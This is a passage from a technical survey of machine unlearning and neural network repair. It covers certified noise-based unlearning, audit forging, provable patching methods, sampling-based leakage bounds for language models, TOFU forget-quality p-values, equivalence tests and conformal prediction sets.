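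Both papers consider regression models in which the number of parameters p grows in proportion to the number of records n. The loss is smooth and convex, with a penalty on large parameters. Zou and colleagues require the ratio of probabilities to stay between e^−ε and e^ε for every set of outcomes, with no δ for exceptions. Gaussian noise cannot satisfy this, because the ratio between two shifted bell curves grows without limit in the tails. They use a form of Laplace noise instead, with a density proportional to

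exp(−ε × length of the noise / r)

Shifting this density by a distance r changes its value at any point by a factor of at most e^ε. But the average length of the noise is p × r/ε, which grows in proportion to the number of parameters, p.

Pandey and colleagues require only that the two models be at least as hard to tell apart as a standard bell curve and the same curve shifted by ε. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation r/ε to each parameter meets this requirement for any number of parameters p, and the length of the noise vector is only about √p × r/ε.

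After the removal of one record, a single Newton step leaves an error of about 1/√n, and two steps leave at most about 1/n. Noise changes a typical prediction by roughly its length divided by √p, because both papers scale the inputs so that predictions stay the same size as p grows. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the results are:

| Newton steps | Noise | Error before noise | Length of the noise | Change in a prediction |
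|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Laplace | 1/√n | √n | 1 |
| Two | Laplace | 1/n | 1 | 1/√n |
| One | Gaussian | 1/√n | 1 | 1/√n |

With one step and Laplace noise, the damage to predictions does not shrink with more data. A second step makes r small enough to compensate for the longer noise vector. Under the (ε, δ) definition, a single step is enough, because the definition permits Gaussian noise, whose extra factor of 4.84 does not grow with p. The number of steps needed therefore depends on whether a certificate may make exceptions for very rare outcomes.

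Pandey and colleagues checked their result on simulated logistic regressions with p parameters and p records, for p from 500 to 5,000. With one step and Laplace noise, the gap in test loss between the edited and retrained models stayed about the same as p grew. With Gaussian noise, it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√p. Both used ε = 0.75, but the protection differs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the definition used with Gaussian noise allows detection 18.5% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the stricter definition used with Laplace noise. The weaker protection makes the Gaussian gap smaller at every p, but it doesn't explain why only that gap shrinks as p grows.

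The Gaussian definition also gives a more precise limit on detection in the worked example. An error of 0.001 under noise of 0.0097 is a shift of 0.10 standard deviations, which an observer with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect at most 6.2% of the time. Reducing the noise to 0.0039 would raise that limit to only 8.2% and lower the coefficient's combined standard error from 0.0123 to 0.0085. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the smaller noise would allow detection up to 0.23% of the time, above the original certificate's limit of 0.17%. Low false-alarm rates matter when an attacker wants to be nearly certain about a few people.

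Both theorems hold for almost all data sets, and only for requests to remove few records. Pandey and colleagues' theorem requires the number of removed records to grow more slowly than n^(1/4), which is about 30 for a million records. Zou and colleagues' limit is n^(1/3), or 100, and larger requests need more Newton steps.

### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

These bounds on r rely on a convex loss, which neural networks lack. Koloskova and colleagues therefore impose a bound of their own:

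1. Shrink the old parameters, if necessary, so that their total length is at most C₀.
2. Take a training step on the remaining data, cutting the gradient to a length of at most C₁, and add Gaussian noise to every parameter. The step may also shrink all the parameters by a fixed fraction.
3. Repeat step 2 until the certificate holds.
4. Fine-tune on the remaining data in the ordinary way, without noise.

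Step 4 cannot weaken the certificate, because it never uses the forget set.

A simpler method adds all the noise at once. Two parameter vectors of length C₀ can be up to 2C₀ apart, so r is 2C₀ in the earlier formula. For a network with 20,000 parameters, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in each parameter would be nearly 1,400 times that parameter's typical size. Spreading the noise over many steps reduces the amount needed at each one.

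Koloskova and colleagues tested both methods on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, after removing a random tenth of the data. In one run on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell to almost zero during 30 noisy steps. The network then overtook a freshly retrained one after about one epoch of fine-tuning, which is one pass through the data. The epochs needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10 were:

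| Target accuracy | Retraining | All noise at once | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

These accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, and the advantage over retraining narrows as the compute budget grows. A more realistic test used a larger network trained on public images, with its last layer replaced by a small three-layer network, so only the new layers had to unlearn anything. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, noisy fine-tuning reached 60% accuracy in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining.

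A provider could instead certify deletions in advance by adding privacy noise during the original training. But the noise needed to protect a group grows at least in proportion to the group's size. On CIFAR-100, this approach never exceeded 20% accuracy within 50 epochs, even at ε = 50, where the certificate guarantees almost nothing.

Koloskova and colleagues interpret the quick recovery as a sign that the network keeps useful information from its original training, but their settings make this doubtful. Each noisy step in the CIFAR-10 run halved the existing parameters. After 30 steps, the direct contribution of an original parameter vector of length 20 had shrunk to a length of about 0.00000002, compared with about 35 for the noise from a single step.

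The theorem supports the same conclusion. It makes no assumptions about the original training, so it also limits how well anyone could distinguish the certified network from an untrained one put through the same steps. If the certified network almost always reaches 50% accuracy in 23 epochs, the untrained one must do so at least 37% of the time. The savings may come mostly from a better starting point for training, and running the procedure on an untrained network would test this.

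Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the method is harder to use on models with more parameters. The drop in accuracy has prompted further work, including *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026).

### Forgetting a whole source of data

The certificates above assume that the provider knows which records to remove. A provider that wants to forget a whole domain, such as toxic language, may find it too expensive to unlearn every example. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, May 2026) applies a hypothesis test to the training data instead of the model. The edited data should be easy to distinguish from the unwanted source and hard to distinguish from the source worth keeping.

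They work out the trade-off for two sources that follow bell curves of equal width, with averages Δ standard deviations apart. If the edited data may drift up to ε standard deviations from the wanted source, it can be at most Δ + ε from the unwanted one. When Δ is 2 and the edited data contains only wanted data, an observer who sees one record and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate can tell the edited source from the unwanted one 64% of the time. A drift of 0.5 raises this to 80%, but the observer can also tell the edited data from the wanted source 12.6% of the time. With toxic language, such a drift would make the data politer than ordinary writing.

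In practice the provider doesn't know the true averages and can only delete records. Suppose there are 9,000 wanted and 1,000 unwanted records, each with a single measurement, and the provider deletes half of the unwanted ones at random. The remaining 500 shift the overall average by 500/9,500 × 2, or about 0.11, where 2 is the distance between the two sources' averages. Allowing for sampling error adds about 0.04 at 95% confidence. The theorem therefore guarantees a drift of no more than about 0.15 and a distance of at least about 1.85 from the unwanted source.

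Pandey and Kulkarni also study deleting the unwanted records that lie furthest from the average of the wanted ones. In one dimension, this gives a better guarantee than random deletion only if the two sources are far enough apart and the provider deletes at least about half of the unwanted records.

These guarantees describe a single bell curve fitted to the remaining data. The curve's average doesn't reveal that 500 unwanted records are still there, and a language model could memorise any of them. The test also doesn't cover an existing model's weights. A model trained from scratch on the edited data would benefit from the deletions, but one already trained on the full data would still have to unlearn the deleted records.

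### Whether the weights can prove unlearning

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can verify unlearning by inspecting a model's weights. Their argument starts from the fact that different data can produce the same training step. Suppose the clinic trains on two patients at a time, and one batch contains a deleted patient who waited 70 minutes and another who waited 50. At θ = 52, the gradient is

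2 × (52 − 70) + 2 × (52 − 50) = −32

Two other patients, who waited 58 and 62 minutes, give

2 × (52 − 58) + 2 × (52 − 62) = −32

Training on either pair moves θ to exactly the same value.

An auditor might therefore ask for a log of the retraining that lists each batch and the parameters after each step. The auditor would recompute every step and accept small discrepancies, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. A dishonest provider could take the log of the original training and replace every batch containing the deleted patient with one that has nearly the same gradient. Every step would pass, although the provider had not retrained or changed the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove that forging is possible with the usual small-batch training, under assumptions about how the data arise, and demonstrate it on standard models and data sets.

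They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, so a provider can demonstrate it only by letting outsiders examine the procedure. They suggest verifiable computation as one possible way to do this, since it lets an outsider check that a particular program ran.

Thudi and colleagues go too far when they also say that their result invalidates all existing approximate unlearning approaches. Forging shows that the same weights are possible without the deleted record, whereas certification requires them to be almost equally probable. If the clinic trained on small random batches, it could end at 52 minutes without the ten deleted patients if it repeatedly drew people with long waits, but this would rarely happen by chance. A certificate already describes the procedure, because its probabilities cover every result the procedure could have produced.

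Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods provide rigorous guarantees, but say that someone must still check that the provider ran the certified algorithm. They are right, because an outsider who sees one released model and doesn't have the training data can't tell whether the provider added noise of 0.0097 or skipped that step.

Auditors could also make forging harder. Thudi and colleagues allow the provider to choose the order of the data freely. An auditor could instead have the provider commit to a data set, then publish a random seed that determines every batch. The provider could then no longer search for convenient substitutes.

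Inspecting a model can still give strong evidence that unlearning failed. If a model outputs a patient's deleted notes word for word, and the notes appear nowhere else in the data, training on the remaining records alone could not plausibly explain the output.

### Proving a patch correct across a region

Certificates for patches do not require probabilities. Many networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Inputs that make the same units positive form a linear region, which has flat boundaries, and the network is a linear function within it. A linear function reaches its largest and smallest values at the corners of such a region, so checking the corners proves a limit on the network's output for the infinitely many inputs inside.

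REASSURE, a method from Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, uses this property to repair a faulty region. It leaves the original network as it is and adds the output of a small patch network. As an invented example, take a network with one input x between 0 and 3:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2)

The output is 0 up to x = 1, rises steadily to 1 at x = 2, and then stays at 1. Suppose the specification says that the output must not exceed 0.5 when x is between 1 and 2. A tester finds that x = 1.8 gives 0.8. The repair has four steps:

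1. Find the linear region that contains the faulty input. At 1.8 only the first unit is positive, so the region runs from 1 to 2.
2. Find the smallest linear correction that meets the specification at both ends. The output at x = 2 must fall by 0.5, and p(x) = −(x − 1)/2 is one solution.
3. Build a switch g that equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 within a distance of 1/γ outside it. The user chooses γ.
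4. Add the patch h = ReLU(p + K(g − 1)) − ReLU(−p + K(g − 1)), where K is the largest size of p over all inputs, here 1.

Inside the region, g is 1, so h equals p and the repaired output is (x − 1)/2. This output ranges from 0 to 0.5, which proves that every input in the region now meets the specification. The repair started from one faulty input and fixed every faulty input between 1.5 and 2.

The patch also affects a narrow strip outside the region. With γ = 10, the output doesn't return to its original value of 1 until about x = 2.05. A larger γ makes the strip narrower but the output steeper. Even at γ = 10, the output rises nearly ten times as steeply there as anywhere in the original network, so a small measurement error in x could change the output more than before.

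Fu and Li prove that REASSURE can always find a repair, and that a large enough γ keeps correct neighbouring regions correct. They tested it on a small network that gives collision-avoidance advice to pilots. REASSURE repaired 87 faulty regions in 2.5 seconds, and accuracy on the training data fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method took 26 seconds and left accuracy at 85.6%. But each REASSURE patch added 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches would add about 5,700 to a network of around 3,000.

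The size of a repaired region also matters. Fu and Li repaired a network that classifies handwritten digits, using 100 misclassified images from its 10,000-image test set. Test accuracy rose from 98% to 99%, so those 100 images account for the whole gain. The proof covers every input in each repaired region, but with 784 pixels per image, the regions may be so small that other misclassified digits fall outside them.

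For an image classifier with 60 million parameters, they attached the patch to a late hidden layer. Correcting the classifier's errors on 50 photographs reduced its accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%, while Sotoudeh and Thakur's method reduced it to 68.9%. With the patch at a hidden layer, the proof covers a region of internal features and no longer guarantees that the patch affects only similar photographs.

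### Provable repair in 2026

Earlier provable repairs for transformers changed only the final layer. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends provable repair to the layer just before it, in transformers that classify text. The method searches for the smallest change that gives every listed faulty input the right label by a chosen margin and preserves the labels on a second list of inputs. The calculation uses a linear approximation, so WARP repeats it until the actual network meets both requirements.

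Running the network on a finite list of inputs would show just as well that it labels them correctly. WARP's more useful guarantee is a radius around each repaired input within which the label cannot change:

radius = margin / (2L)

Here L limits how quickly the margin can change. But the radius applies to the numbers that enter the repaired layer, and the theorem doesn't establish how far replacing a word with a synonym would move them. In experiments, WARP outperformed methods based on ordinary fine-tuning by up to 18.8 percentage points on unseen attacks. Hsu and colleagues also note that ROME and similar factual editors have no formal guarantees of correctness.

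*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (November 2026) presents a way to repair the safety proof for a neural network that controls a physical system, instead of repairing the network. The proofs use barrier certificates, which are functions that separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. When a new obstacle invalidated the old certificate in one benchmark, local repair took 13.5 seconds, while fully retraining the certificate did not finish within two hours. On two other benchmarks, local repair failed because the repair region was too small, at 0.6 times its default size.

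Repair is harder when a patch may change only a few existing parameters. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers the problem of deciding whether changing at most k parameters can make a network meet its specification. This requires searching over possible changes and checking each one against every input. When the new values must come from a finite grid, the problem belongs to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe contains harder problems than NP. The paper includes a conjecture that repair is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ. REASSURE avoids this search by adding parameters rather than changing existing ones.

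According to the same paper, practical tools search over continuous weights and then round them. A proof about the unrounded weights may not hold after rounding. This risk is real, since Nusrat and Nusrat's repaired networks stopped working when run in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Proofs over regions and tests on samples

If the patch in the one-input example had left a fault between x = 1.995 and x = 2, which is 0.5% of the region, a test on 299 inputs drawn uniformly at random from the region would miss it 22% of the time. Passing that test would show only, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of such inputs fail. The region proof rules out every fault in the region, including small ones that an attacker could search for and use every time.

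But the proof doesn't establish how often real inputs fall inside the region, or whether the network behaves well outside it. A test on inputs drawn from actual use covers each region in proportion to how often its inputs occur. It also works without a mathematical specification, because a person can judge each output. Nobody can write inequalities that describe every prompt asking for Alice's address, so a provider who wants to know how often a language model reveals the address has to sample prompts and count the responses that contain it.

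## Bounding how often an unlearned language model still leaks

Deployed language models usually sample their words, but researchers mostly test unlearning with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word at every step and so gives the same answer every time.

### Greedy and sampled answers

Suppose an unlearned model, when asked where Alice lives, begins with a refusal 95% of the time and with her street name 5% of the time. Greedy decoding always produces the refusal, so a test that uses it would find no leak. With sampling, someone who asks the question 14 times has a better than even chance of seeing the street name.

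In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured how much leakage greedy decoding can miss. They unlearned a Llama model with one billion parameters using NPO (negative preference optimisation), a popular method that makes the forgotten answers less likely than they were in the original model. They then asked it the 400 questions in the largest forget set of TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. Greedy decoding leaked on 19% of the questions, and 20.5% of sampled answers leaked. These rates are close because two opposite differences almost cancelled out. On the questions with a safe greedy answer, 10.7% of sampled answers still leaked, while on the questions where the greedy answer leaked, only 62.4% of sampled answers did.

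A leak may need only one unlikely token. In another of their tests, a model was supposed to forget that a driving test in Northern Ireland costs £45.50. After a pound sign, it gave "4" an average probability of 18%. After "£4", it gave "5" an average of 64%, and the final "0" averaged 86%. These averages come from just two leaking answers, but they illustrate how a model can become more confident once it has started to leak.

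### From a count of leaks to a bound

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, turn sampled answers into a confidence statement:

1. Fix the prompt, the model's weights and the sampling settings.
2. Draw n independent answers to the prompt.
3. Score each answer for leakage, either as yes or no or on a scale from 0 to 1.
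4. Compute an upper bound on the probability that the next answer leaks.

For yes-or-no scores they use the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the highest leak rate at which a test would still have a probability α of finding so few leaks. With S leaks, it equals the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S. If no answer leaks, the calculation is simple:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

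Scholten and colleagues use 1,024 answers and α = 0.01. With no leaks, the 99% upper bound on the leak rate is about 0.45%. One leak would raise it to 0.65%, and five would raise it to 1.3%.

A leak rate of 0.45% means a 36% chance of at least one leak in 100 answers (1 − 0.9955¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.36). To show that this chance is below 1%, the provider would need about 46,000 answers without a leak.

Graded scores suit cases where an answer can reveal part of a secret. One common score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the reply in the same order. Here Scholten and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With confidence 1 − α, the probability that the next score exceeds x is at most

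share of the n scores above x + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

The second term is a safety margin of about 4.7 percentage points at the same settings. It is this large because the bound holds for every x at once, so the tester can look at the scores before deciding how much leakage is too much. A tester who fixes x in advance can treat each score as a yes-or-no result, according to whether it exceeds x, and use Clopper–Pearson instead. If no score exceeds x, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.45%, whereas DKW would need about 114,000 answers to get that low.

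Both bounds require the tester to choose n beforehand. A tester who reruns the test with a new random seed whenever a leak appears and reports only the clean run has no valid bound.

### Correcting for many prompts

If a provider tests 400 prompts and computes a separate 99% bound for each, it should expect as many as four of the bounds to be wrong. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of prompts. With α = 0.01/400 and no leaks in 1,024 answers, the bound for each prompt rises from 0.45% to 1.03%, and all 400 bounds hold together with at least 99% confidence. The DKW margin rises from 4.7 to 7.2 percentage points. The correction loses little precision, but sampling 1,024 answers for each of the 400 prompts takes about 410,000 answers in total.

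If the provider only wants the average leak rate over a population of prompts, it should draw prompts at random from that population and sample one answer to each. This gives a single sample of yes-or-no outcomes and needs no correction. However, an average can hide a serious failure. If one prompt in 400 leaks every time and the others never do, the average leak rate is only 0.25%.

### Leaks in existing methods, and an entropy remedy

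Scholten and colleagues tested a Llama-2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that it had. With sampling, the upper bound on the leak rate exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. With 1,024 answers, the bound exceeds 10% only if about 80 of them leak, and the 99% lower bound is then about 6%, so the model was still giving answers that counted as leaks. A high upper bound alone would not show this, since a test with very few answers would also produce one. The scorer counted any answer containing the question's keyword, so some of the counted leaks may have been guesses.

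They also tested four unlearning methods on TOFU with Phi-1.5, a small language model. For gradient ascent and GradDiff, sampled answers had the same average ROUGE-L score as greedy answers, but individual answers varied considerably. This evidence doesn't fully support their claim that sampling breaks all the leading methods, because the detailed comparisons on TOFU show 1,024 answers to a single question.

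The proposed remedy penalizes entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, on questions about the forget set. A small reward for entropy on the remaining data can keep other answers varied. The remedy also switches the model to greedy decoding whenever the model's average confidence in an answer exceeds 0.9. As the penalty increased, the variation in answers to those questions about the forget set approached zero. General ability changed little on two of the three forget sets, but on the third it fell from 0.503 to 0.469 at the strongest penalty.

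The entropy penalty makes sampled answers resemble the greedy one, so it helps only if the greedy answer is safe. If Alice's address is still the most likely answer after unlearning, the penalty makes the model give it more often.

### Leakage over repeated attempts

Reisizadeh and colleagues define leak@k as the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, this is the probability that at least one of the k answers leaks. For one prompt with leak rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a bound on p also bounds leak@k. The 36% above is such a bound.

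Unlike an average leak rate, leak@k reflects how leaks are distributed across prompts. NPO's leak rate on TOFU averaged 20.6%. If every question had leaked at that rate, 84% would have leaked at least once in eight answers. The measured figure was 47.6%, because the leaks were concentrated in some questions.

To estimate leak@k, they draw 200 answers per prompt and average the highest score over every possible group of k. If c of the 200 answers leak, the estimate is

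1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One leak gives an estimate of 64% at k = 128, and no leaks give zero. The zero is only an estimate. With 99% confidence, 200 clean answers rule out leak rates above 2.3%, but at that rate the chance of a leak in 128 answers is still 95%.

The experiments used TOFU with the one-billion-parameter Llama model, news articles from the MUSE benchmark with the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, with Zephyr-7B. For TOFU, a separate language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The table shows the TOFU results when the model could sample any word.

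| Model or method | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained model | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors, yet it "leaked" on 62.2% of the questions within 128 answers. It was guessing, and some facts, such as a novelist's genre, are easy to guess. The leakage due to incomplete unlearning is therefore closer to NPO's excess over the retrained model, about 12 points, than to NPO's full 74.5%. On the news articles, NPO's score rose from 0.23 for one answer to 0.94 for 128, but the published table has no retrained model for comparison. Guessing matters there too, since the retrained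 model gave the correct answer, 669, in at least one of 64 attempts when asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland.

On multiple-choice questions, accuracy that rises with the number of tries, k, is weak evidence of a leak, because random guessing among four options hits the right one at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time. Reisizadeh and colleagues also had a language model judge free-form answers on WMDP. Leakage still rose with k for RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal activations on forgotten topics. NPO showed no leakage, but only because it produced gibberish.

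They object that the entropy remedy works by making the model's answers less varied, whereas good unlearning should keep the variety and ensure that sensitive words never appear. They also found slightly more leakage with the penalty than with NPO alone. This isn't a close replication, though, because they used a different model, a learning rate ten times smaller, and a version of the loss that omitted the reward for variety on the remaining data.

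RULE, the paper's own method, samples answers from the partly unlearned model, adds those that leak to the forget set, and unlearns again. It leaked far less than the other methods in the table, but it was tested on the same questions it had trained on, so reworded questions might extract more answers. It also gave correct answers much less often than the retrained model. This is good if exposure is the only concern, but it makes the two models easy to tell apart, so RULE could not meet a strict indistinguishability guarantee. An attacker who knows the plausible answers might even identify the correct one because the model avoids it.

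Sampling settings strongly affected leakage. Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely words whose probabilities add up to p, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. On TOFU, leakage barely rose with more attempts when p was 0.2, even at a high temperature, but it did rise when p was 1, even at a low temperature. Scholten and colleagues used p = 0.9, so a bound from their tests would not apply to a model deployed with p = 1.

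### The TOFU p-value

Many papers report a different kind of confidence statement, called forget quality, which *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced and *TULIP* (2026) still used in September 2026. For each forgotten question, the tester computes a truth ratio for both the unlearned and the retrained model. This ratio is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased correct one, with an adjustment for length. The tester then applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds D, the largest gap between the two models in the share of questions whose truth ratio falls below any given value. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both models' truth ratios had the same distribution.

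Maini and colleagues interpret a high p-value as strong forgetting. But a high p-value can also mean that the test had too few questions. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives a useful approximation for n forgotten questions:

p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²)

The same difference between models, D = 0.2, gives a p-value of 0.40 with 40 questions and 0.0007 with 200, so it passes the usual threshold of 0.05 in the smaller test and fails in the larger one. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) notes that p-values fall for every method when the forget set grows from 40 questions to 200, partly because the test becomes more powerful.

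The effect appears in Maini and colleagues' checks, which compared retrained models with a pre-trained model that had never been trained on any of the invented authors. The gaps below follow from their p-values and the approximation.

| Forgotten questions | Gap needed for p below 0.05 | Pre-trained model's gap | Pre-trained model's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.165 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
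| 400 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.003 |

The p-value fell as the gap narrowed. The pre-trained model also failed the two larger tests, even though it had no information about the forgotten authors, so a low p-value doesn't prove a leak either.

Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish can get a high p-value, so they pair the p-value with a measure of general ability. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports a p-value of 0.58 for a model whose text had become largely incoherent.

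The choice of reference answer matters as well. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, applied gradient ascent to TOFU's smallest forget set. The base-10 logarithm of the p-value improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still repeated forgotten answers word for word. When they replaced the paraphrased answers with the original ones, the score dropped to −31.05. (A test with 40 questions per model cannot produce a score below about −23, so the size of the drop is doubtful.)

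### Testing for equivalence

The p-value is the wrong tool because the test behind it assumes the models are the same until data show otherwise. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend equivalence testing, which instead requires evidence that any difference is small. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a difference above the margin in either direction. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives a practical introduction to the procedure.

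A simpler way to do the same calculation is to check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the models lies entirely within the margin. If it does, the models count as equivalent at the 5% level. Drug regulators use this rule for generic medicines, requiring the interval for the ratio of the two drugs' measurements to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

Suppose a provider accepts a difference of up to 5 percentage points in leak rate. The unlearned model leaks 1 point more often than the retrained one, with a standard error of 2 points from 400 unrelated questions.

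| Questions | Ordinary p-value | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.87 | −9.4 to 11.4 | Not established |
| 400 | 0.62 | −2.3 to 4.3 | Yes |
| 40,000 | Below 0.001 | 0.7 to 1.3 | Yes |

The smallest test provides the least evidence, yet it would get the best forget-quality score because it has the highest p-value. The largest test detects a difference and shows that it is too small to matter.

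TOFU's gap D could be tested in the same way. With 95% confidence, the DKW inequality applied to both models limits the true gap to at most 0.15 above the observed gap for 400 independent questions. For 40, the size of the smallest forget set, that margin grows to 0.47, so even an observed gap of zero could not rule out a very large true gap.

The margin should allow for training randomness. Cho and colleagues compare models retrained with different seeds and use the difference between them as a baseline. An unlearned model shouldn't have to match a retrained model more closely than another retrained model does. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) similarly warns that a sensitive test would reject a validly retrained model if the two training procedures differed slightly. It proposes testing whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model than to the original. But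 the null hypothesis is still that unlearning succeeded, so a small sample would again make the method more likely to pass.

Equivalence tests are only starting to appear in unlearning research. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) used them on image classifiers to compare three ways of choosing which weights to update. On one data set, the three were equivalent in how much of the forgotten class could be recovered from the network's internal features. But all three were about 52 points worse than retraining, so equivalence between two unlearning methods does not show that either one worked.

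*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models unlearned with NPO were equivalent to the same models before fine-tuning, within a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. No comparison established equivalence, and the paper cites this as evidence that unlearning did not restore the models. That doesn't follow, because failing to show equivalence doesn't show a difference. One Dutch score differed by 0.021, well inside the margin, so that comparison was inconclusive.

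### What the leakage bound does not cover

Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds apply to fixed inputs. A 0.45% bound on leakage for "Where does Alice live?" does not apply when someone asks for directions to her house or continues a conversation in which the model has already named her street.

The bound is on how often the scorer reports a leak, which may differ from how often the model leaks. In one of Reisizadeh and colleagues' examples, the correct answer was that an author writes historical fiction, and the model answered fantasy. The wrong answer still scored 0.8 out of 1 on ROUGE-L because most of the sentence matched. Missed leaks are more dangerous than false alarms because they make the bound too low. If a scorer has an 80% chance of catching each leak, a bound of 0.45% becomes 0.56%. If it always misses a certain kind of leak, such as an address in another language,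 no number of clean answers can bound how often that kind occurs.

Finally, the bound applies only to the weights that the provider tested. Later fine-tuning can restore knowledge that unlearning appeared to remove.

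## Prediction sets and confidence in unlearned classifiers

A classifier reports a probability for every label, so a single run shows how strongly it still favours the right label for a forgotten image, whereas a tester has to sample a language model many times to estimate how often it leaks. The classifier's probabilities may be badly calibrated, and unlearning can worsen the calibration, but conformal prediction can still turn them into prediction sets that contain the right label at a chosen rate.

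### Building a prediction set

The simplest version is split conformal prediction. For a 95% rate, it has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that play no part in training or editing. These form the calibration set.
2. Give each example a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to its true label.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
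4. For a new case, compute the same score for every possible label, and put each label that scores at or below the threshold into the set.

With 2,000 calibration images, the threshold is the 1,901st lowest score. Suppose it is 0.883. A label then enters the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 11.7%, so an image with probabilities of 70% for cat and 25% for dog gets the set {cat, dog}.

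The guarantee requires the new case and the calibration examples to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally probable. The score of the new case's true label is then equally likely to have any rank among the 2,001 scores, and the chance that it ranks 1,901st or lower is just over 95%. A poor model still reaches 95%, but it needs larger sets. For a particular calibration set of 2,000 images, the actual rate is usually within a percentage point of 95%.

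### Why an edit requires a new threshold

An edit changes the model's probabilities, so the old threshold no longer gives the stated coverage. *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares retraining with 11 unlearning methods for image classifiers. At the 90% level, the threshold was 0.192 for a retrained network and 0.572 for one fine-tuned on forgotten images with random labels. Using 0.192 for the second network would cover fewer than 80% of new images, because that network needs about 0.234 to reach 80%.

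A new threshold restores the guarantee for images that resemble the calibration set, but the forgotten images may not resemble it. The original network trained on them, so it usually gives higher probabilities to their true labels than to those of unseen images. The sets will cover more than 95% of the forgotten images if unlearning leaves some of this extra confidence in place, and less than 95% if it pushes the probabilities below those of unseen images.

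Retraining doesn't always make the forgotten images exchangeable with the calibration set. Shi and colleagues tested a "worst-case" forget set, chosen to be hard to unlearn. A network retrained without these images labelled every one correctly, and its prediction sets always contained the true label, so the images must have been very easy to classify.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability may fail, and they use conformal prediction to measure forgetting, without claiming its guarantee.

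### The fake forgetting study

Shi and colleagues ran their main experiment with ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. They removed a random 5,000 of the 50,000 training images and used 2,000 calibration images to build 95% prediction sets. They found that many of the images the unlearned network mislabelled still had their true label in the prediction set. They call this fake forgetting, because researchers often treat an image as forgotten if the unlearned network mislabels it.

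| Method | Mislabelled forgotten images | True label still in the set | Share | Implied coverage of all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 431 | 132 | 30.6% | 94.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the remaining data | 192 | 112 | 58.3% | 98.4% |
| Random labels | 380 | 173 | 45.5% | 95.9% |
| SSD | 25 | 2 | 8.0% | 99.5% |

The last column assumes that the sets cover every correctly labelled image. For the retrained network, this gives 5,000 − 431 + 132 = 4,701 covered images, or 94.0%. Its sets covered 94.4% of test images, so it handled the forgotten images much like other images it was not trained on.

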